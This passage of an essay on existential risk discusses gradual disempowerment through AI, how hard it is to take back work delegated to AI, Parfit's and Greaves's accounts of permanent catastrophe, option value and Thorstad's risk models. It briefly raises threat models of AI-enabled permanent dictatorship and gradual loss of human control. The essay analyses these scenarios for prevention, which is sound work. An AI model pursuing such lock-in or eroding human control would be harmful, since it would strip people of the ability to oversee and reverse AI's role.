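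The differences between countries are a better reason for hope. Any countries that kept people in important roles would show that it could be done, and they could help others change course, as unaffected regions can when a collapse isn't worldwide. But they would have to survive competition with countries that had automated more, and nobody knows how large their disadvantage would be.

The change might not stay gradual if people resist it. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden social break, before the technology arrives, between people who depend on the AI industry and those it has displaced. He calls this a social singularity. Such a conflict could stop the gradual loss of human control or do great damage itself.

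People may also have no clear moment at which to react. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that people can picture a definite event such as a nuclear war or an epidemic, while accumulated harm can develop through many small decisions, with no single event that reveals the pattern. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed the whole industry within weeks, but if a ministry began to accept its software's recommendations without reading them, there would be no comparable alarm at the time.

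Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, develops this worry in a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think a bad accident is the most likely way to win public support for a ban on dangerous AI. She argues that a risk that builds gradually might not cause such an accident in time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortages caused no failures that might have prompted stricter rules, and the system seemed sound until it had almost no slack left.

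Careful regulators could miss the danger too. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, governments should not choose a policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that whether a policy is allowed depends on whether governments judge decisions one at a time or together. The principle does not require them to combine the risks. Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% risk of disaster, and makes 200 separate decisions to use AI, each adding an independent 0.05% risk. If it judged each decision separately, it would approve all 200, and the total risk would be about 9.5%.

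Vredenburgh suggests copying the tests that central banks began using after 2008 to see how banks would cope with sudden shocks. This would suit Kasirzadeh's scenario well, because such tests can reveal lost resilience before a real shock occurs. It would be harder to apply to gradual disempowerment, because no number measures how much say people have in the way that a bank's accounts show its reserves. Vredenburgh accepts that such measures still need developing.

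### Taking back what people have delegated

A simpler objection to the whole argument is that people can switch the software off. An office that lets an AI system approve loans can give the job back to its staff tomorrow, if it still has staff who know how to do it. If a country stopped training radiologists because software read scans better, it could ban the software in a day but would wait about a decade for new radiologists. Delegating the work would have been easy, but reversing that decision would be slow and expensive, which is a form of hysteresis. Hysteresis alone doesn't make the change permanent, because the country could start training people again.

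Reversing a shift to AI labour becomes harder when it also means falling behind. A company that brought people back while its competitors didn't might go bankrupt, and a government might fear for its security. Each might be willing to reverse if the others did too, so they would need to coordinate. Countries have sometimes done so, for instance when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and a country that gave up AI labour might lose much more.

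Evidence from 2026 shows rapid delegation in at least one company, Anthropic, where AI systems came within months to do about a quarter of research and development under only high-level supervision. But this is one AI company, and the figure measures use more than dependence, since its researchers could still do the work themselves, though more slowly. For whole economies, Kulveit and colleagues cite the long-run share of American output that goes to labour, which had hardly changed when they wrote.

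They propose better indicators, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of popular culture that people still create. These would measure how much people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. A hospital or a tax office could test that by working without its AI systems for a week each year. If the week became harder each year, its staff would know they were losing the ability to take the work back before they had lost it completely.

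## What speed and permanence add to the case for prevention

A hospital that practises working without its AI systems spends resources on protection it may never need, and so does a country that stores a year's grain. The value of such protection depends partly on whether the loss it guards against would be permanent. Many philosophers who write about threats to humanity think a permanent loss would be so much worse than a temporary one that preventing it should come before almost everything else.

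### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last 1% could prevent nearly all of civilised history.

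With eight billion people alive, a war that killed 99% of them would cause 7.92 billion deaths. Killing everyone would add only 80 million more, but it would also prevent all future lives, which Sagan estimated at 500 trillion.

Parfit thought two quite different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that future people would have had. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness but cares about science, art and progress towards a just world, and expects the greatest achievements to come in future centuries. McMahan (1986) applied similar reasoning to nuclear deterrence, arguing that asking whether Americans would be "better red than dead" leaves out people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, the effects of a nuclear war on future generations.

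Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think, using a catastrophe that kills 80% instead of 99%. Among British participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the difference between that catastrophe and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and that one. The figure was 19% in an American sample and 37% among Oxford students. It was 50% among British participants who were reminded of the long-term consequences, and 77% among those told that survivors would have a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way". So part of the disagreement with Parfit seems to be about how long and how good the future would be. Some of it comes from people thinking mainly of the immediate deaths.

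### What the comparison takes for granted

Parfit's argument works only if the future will be long and good on balance, and if future lives or achievements count even when nobody alive today benefits from them. *Reasons and Persons* defends the claim about future lives and achievements at length. On the future's length, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) points out that recent defenders of longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future should largely determine what we do now, all rely on the far future's astronomical scale. One of them, Nick Beckstead, starts from the premise that humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years.

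The comparison also assumes that survivors of the 99% war would probably recover. Let $F$ be the value of the future after peace, and $q$ the chance that the survivors regain a future just as good. If $F is so large that we can ignore the deaths in the war, the expected loss is $(1-q)F$ in going from peace to the 99% war, and $qF$ in going from there to extinction. The second loss is nine times the first if $q$ is 90%, but equal to it if $q$ is 50%. Someone who thinks that recovery would probably fail should therefore agree with most people that the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, although few people hold that view for this reason.

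### Three tests for permanence

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) uses imaginary cases to work out what "permanent" should mean. In one, a totalitarian government takes over the world and will probably last until humans die out, but people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. Greaves thinks the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe despite that chance.

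The case is a problem for anyone who measures humanity's potential by the best future still possible. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the dictatorship is worth 5, and the takeover leaves a 1% chance of a free future. The best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, so by that measure nothing has been lost. But the expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, falls from 100 to $0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 100$, or about 6. Greaves adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom.

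She also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. But a dictatorship is dangerous because people in power don't act well, so that measure would leave out much of the danger.

Greaves therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value. She compares the loss with what humanity would lose by going extinct immediately and painlessly, and suggests that 90% of that amount might be enough to count, though 50% would also be reasonable. If people did overthrow the dictatorship, she could describe this as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as the catastrophe was bad.

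In another of Greaves's cases, the dictatorship uses AI to make itself impossible to remove, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else organises a resistance and reasonably hopes to win. If they discovered the truth years later, their estimate of humanity's prospects would fall sharply, although the discovery would not have changed the prospects themselves. Greaves wants the takeover, not the discovery, to count as the catastrophe.

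Greaves gets this result by asking what an event would cause instead of what it would reveal. Suppose people give the lock-in a 10% probability. If they found strong evidence for it and updated in the ordinary way, they might raise that to nearly 100%. But finding evidence can't cause a lock-in. So Greaves imagines the same evidence appearing in every situation they consider possible, without changing whether the lock-in is real. The probability stays at 10%, and in the other 90% of cases the evidence is misleading. As with Ord's point of no return, the outcome can be settled long before most people have evidence of it.

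In the third case, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than are expected to ever live after 2200, and tortures them all for their entire lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as large as in human extinction, even though humanity recovers completely.

Greaves includes "permanent" in her preferred definition partly to exclude cases like this one, because the dangers that worry people in practice reduce value across the whole future. She treats permanence as a restriction that directs attention to realistic cases. A short disaster could be as bad as a permanent loss if enough people suffered, so ranking dangers by permanence is a shortcut that works only where most of the loss comes from how long it lasts.

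### Ranking two hazards

Suppose a government is comparing two hazards. Hazard A is more likely to cause a collapse, but a collapse caused by hazard B is much more likely to be final.

| | Chance of collapse | Chance that a collapse is final | Chance of a final collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Hazard B | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Hazard A, if recovery is harder | 5% | 20% | 1% |

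B is five times as likely as A to cause a final collapse if a collapse caused by A has a 2% chance of being final, but A is twice as likely as B if that chance is 20%. The two are equally likely at 10%, which is well within the range of disagreement about whether an industrial society would rebuild. Someone who thought 2% and 20% equally likely should use the average, 11%, which gives A a 0.55% chance of causing a final collapse, slightly higher than B's 0.5%.

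This comparison leaves out collapses that people recover from. Let $K$ be the harm of a recoverable collapse and $L$ the harm of a final one. On the original figures, the expected harm is $0.049K + 0.001L$ from A and $0.005K + 0.005L$ from B. B is worse only if $L$ is more than eleven times $K$. Parfit would think $L$ thousands or millions of times larger than $K$, so for him B would be clearly worse. Someone who counted only the people alive today might well think A worse, especially if most of them would die in either kind of collapse.

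Even then, the government couldn't decide where to spend its money from the ranking alone. If a programme could halve the risk from A, it would lower the chance of a final collapse by 0.05 percentage points. If the same money could reduce the risk from B by only a twentieth, it would lower that chance by 0.025 points. Working on A would do more to prevent a final collapse, although B is the greater danger.

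### More time and more attempts

Speed affects these figures mainly by changing how many times people can try to respond. Suppose people can make ten attempts to reverse a slow decline, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The probability that all ten fail is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If a sudden disaster leaves time for only one attempt, the probability of failure is 80%.

As with Rodriguez's scattered groups of survivors, the 11% figure holds only if the attempts are independent of one another. If there is a 10% chance that no attempt could ever work, the figure rises to about 20%.

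The decline may also weaken the institutions that would have to reverse it. Suppose the first attempt to reverse it has a 20% chance of success, and the chance halves with each further attempt. The chance that all ten attempts fail is then about 65%, and more attempts would hardly lower it. More than half of the total chance of success comes from the first attempt. Early action is therefore almost as important in such a slow decline as in a sudden disaster, even though the final loss may be decades away. Gradual disempowerment through AI would be an example if people lost the power to reverse it as they delegated more to AI.

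The speed of a threat only partly indicates how much danger people are in. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them may already be too wide, even if it stops growing. Governments therefore need to know how much safety margin they have and how fast it is shrinking.

Speed also affects when people have to prepare. When a danger develops over decades, they can watch for signs of trouble and change course. Safeguards against a danger that could do its damage in hours, such as nuclear war, have to be in place beforehand, and people must pay for them without knowing whether they will need them.

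### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why someone might reasonably put off an irreversible action even if it looks like the better choice today. Suppose a town could drain a marsh and gain farmland worth 10. The intact marsh is equally likely to be worth 18 or nothing, and scientists will know which in ten years. Its expected value is 9, so if the town had to make a final decision today, it should drain the marsh.

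If the town waits until it knows the marsh's value, it can drain a worthless marsh and keep a valuable one. The average result is 14, which is 4 more than the town would get by draining now. Waiting is worthwhile if the harvests lost in the meantime are worth less than 4. The benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more is called option value. If people could cheaply restore a drained marsh, the town could farm it in the meantime and would have no such reason to wait.

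When a loss would be permanent, people have reason to preserve their ability to prevent it, but the speed of the collapse limits how long they can wait for evidence before acting. A community might need ten years to learn whether a chemical is destroying its fishery, when the fish would stop breeding in five if it is. If the community keeps using the chemical while it studies the problem, it could learn the answer too late to save the fishery.

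In his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this idea into a rule that regulators should be willing to pay something to preserve their options when they don't know how likely an irreversible harm is or when it might happen. But precautions can also be irreversible. Money spent on a sea wall can't be spent on hospitals, and a world government strong enough to stop every dangerous project might be impossible to remove if it became tyrannical. Option value therefore supports reversible precautions much more strongly than permanent ones. A temporary halt to a dangerous technology would keep more options open than an irrevocable ban, which could itself be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition.

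### If the future will be short anyway

Many people who think preventing existential catastrophes is overwhelmingly important also think such catastrophes are quite likely. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if the risk is high and stays high, preventing a catastrophe this century is worth much less than they suppose, because a final collapse destroys only the future that people would otherwise have had.

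His simplest model gives each century of human life the same value $v$ and the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$ but can't affect later centuries. Their chance of surviving this century rises by $fr$. If they survive, they can expect $1/r$ centuries' worth of value, counting this one, so the cut is worth

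$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth fifty centuries. Each reduction is therefore worth half a century, which is a great deal, but not obviously more than people could achieve by other means, such as reducing poverty.

These figures also affect the comparison of hazards A and B. If the background risk is 20% a century, a final collapse destroys at most about five centuries' worth of value, so A is worse than B if a recoverable collapse destroys more than about half a century's worth. Several generations of hunger and disorder could easily wipe out that much. If the background risk is 0.1%, the threshold rises from half a century's worth to about ninety centuries' worth. The weight permanence deserves therefore depends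 partly on how safe the future would be without the catastrophe.

Thorstad also tests less restrictive assumptions. If each century is worth more than the one before, reducing the risk is worth more, but a high background risk still greatly lowers the value of doing so. Even cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century is worth only about five ninths of the value of one century.

He thinks the best solution is to suppose that humanity is passing through a short time of perils. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

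Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Some people expect wealthier societies to spend more on safety, but he points out that safety technology can create new dangers. For example, a machine that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects that many dangers don't recur every century. For example, people may have to get through the development of superintelligent AI only once, and superintelligent AI may prove impossible. The reply also gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the author called it "just my subjective judgement".

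Even a much lower figure would make a large difference. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century, but sees a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this century. Surviving this century is then worth $0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000$, or about 105 centuries. Nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance that the risk falls. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly argues that anyone unsure which model is right should give some probability to a long and safe future.

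This is a strong reply to Thorstad's simplest model, because it is hard to justify being nearly certain that the risk will stay high. But the reply makes the case for prevention depend on an estimate that nobody can check. Someone who put the chance of a safe future at 1 in 100,000 would get almost exactly Thorstad's original answer.

### People who may never exist

On a person-affecting view of ethics, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who never exist can't suffer a loss, so Sagan's 500 trillion future lives would not count against extinction. Extinction would still be terrible for everyone who died, but going from 99% to 100% dead would add only the harm to the last 1%.

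Parfit's main reply is the non-identity problem. Suppose a country adopts a policy of using up its resources, which leaves people three centuries later much poorer. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed. If these people's lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made anyone worse off, yet it seems clearly wrong. Parfit concluded that we need a principle about how many people live and how well they live, whoever they turn out to be, but he admitted that he had not found a satisfactory one.

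Another objection, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is that person-affecting views can make our obligations depend on whether a person in one possible future is the same person as someone in another. It would be strange if what we owe to future people depended on such a metaphysical puzzle. But the objection is hardly decisive, since philosophers also disagree about the alternatives. For example, adding up happiness implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

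Many people who accept a person-affecting view think it is bad to create a miserable life, even though they see no duty to create a happy one. They might care little about extinction as such but consider a permanent dictatorship dreadful, because the longer a bad future lasts, the more people live through it.

*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes a more extreme view, antinatalism, which holds that extinction would be better than humanity's long survival even if future people would be happy. An antinatalist could accept every estimate of how likely a catastrophe is to be final and still reject Parfit's ranking. Such people are rare. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), fewer than one in ten participants in the United States and China thought extinction within the next hundred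 years would be good.

### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the usual definitions of existential risk build in a contested ideal of humanity's future, often one with advanced technology and enormous populations. A world that stayed at a modest level of technology might then count as an existential catastrophe, like extinction, although many people would be content to live in it. They think a small and unrepresentative group has had too much influence over these judgements. They also worry that the high stakes could seem to justify dangerous measures, such as mass surveillance.

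Greaves accepts that her definition is evaluative, since people discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad. She suggests that researchers could study particular events, such as an AI-enabled lock-in, in less value-laden terms and discuss separately how bad they would be. This partly answers the objection, since people with different ideals can still agree on how likely a war is to cause extinction or leave survivors without industry.

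The permanence of a loss doesn't settle who should decide how much to spend on preventing it. The people who would pay today may reasonably want a say, and future people can't have one. This is a reason to make the decision more openly, but it doesn't show that permanent losses deserve less attention. Many of the people consulted might choose to give them more.

### Whether a recoverable collapse can be as urgent

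A recoverable collapse can still be as deadly as the Black Death. Someone can think extinction would be worse and still think it wrong for a government to neglect a famine to reduce a tiny chance of extinction.

Most Americans seem to prioritize present problems. When Coleman and colleagues asked participants to rank eight issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another survey, the median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. In a further sample, an exercise that made the stakes more vivid lowered that threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't change how people ranked extinction against other issues. Coleman and colleagues conclude that people don't mainly base their priorities on these probabilities.

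Parfit's supporters can reply that participants gave these answers because they did not think about the scale of the future. The earlier survey gives this reply some support, since a short reminder of the long-term consequences changed many people's comparison of extinction with near-extinction. But participants may also think that people in danger now have a special claim to help, and a reminder about future generations does not refute that view.

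A recoverable collapse could also make a final one more likely, because survivors would be weaker when they faced the next danger. An estimate of the harm from a recoverable collapse should include this added risk.

Urgency also depends on deadlines. A government might have one year to prevent a famine and fifty years to prevent a final catastrophe. If preventing the catastrophe would take ten years, the government can reasonably deal with the famine first. If it would take forty-nine and a half years, the government has to start on both now.
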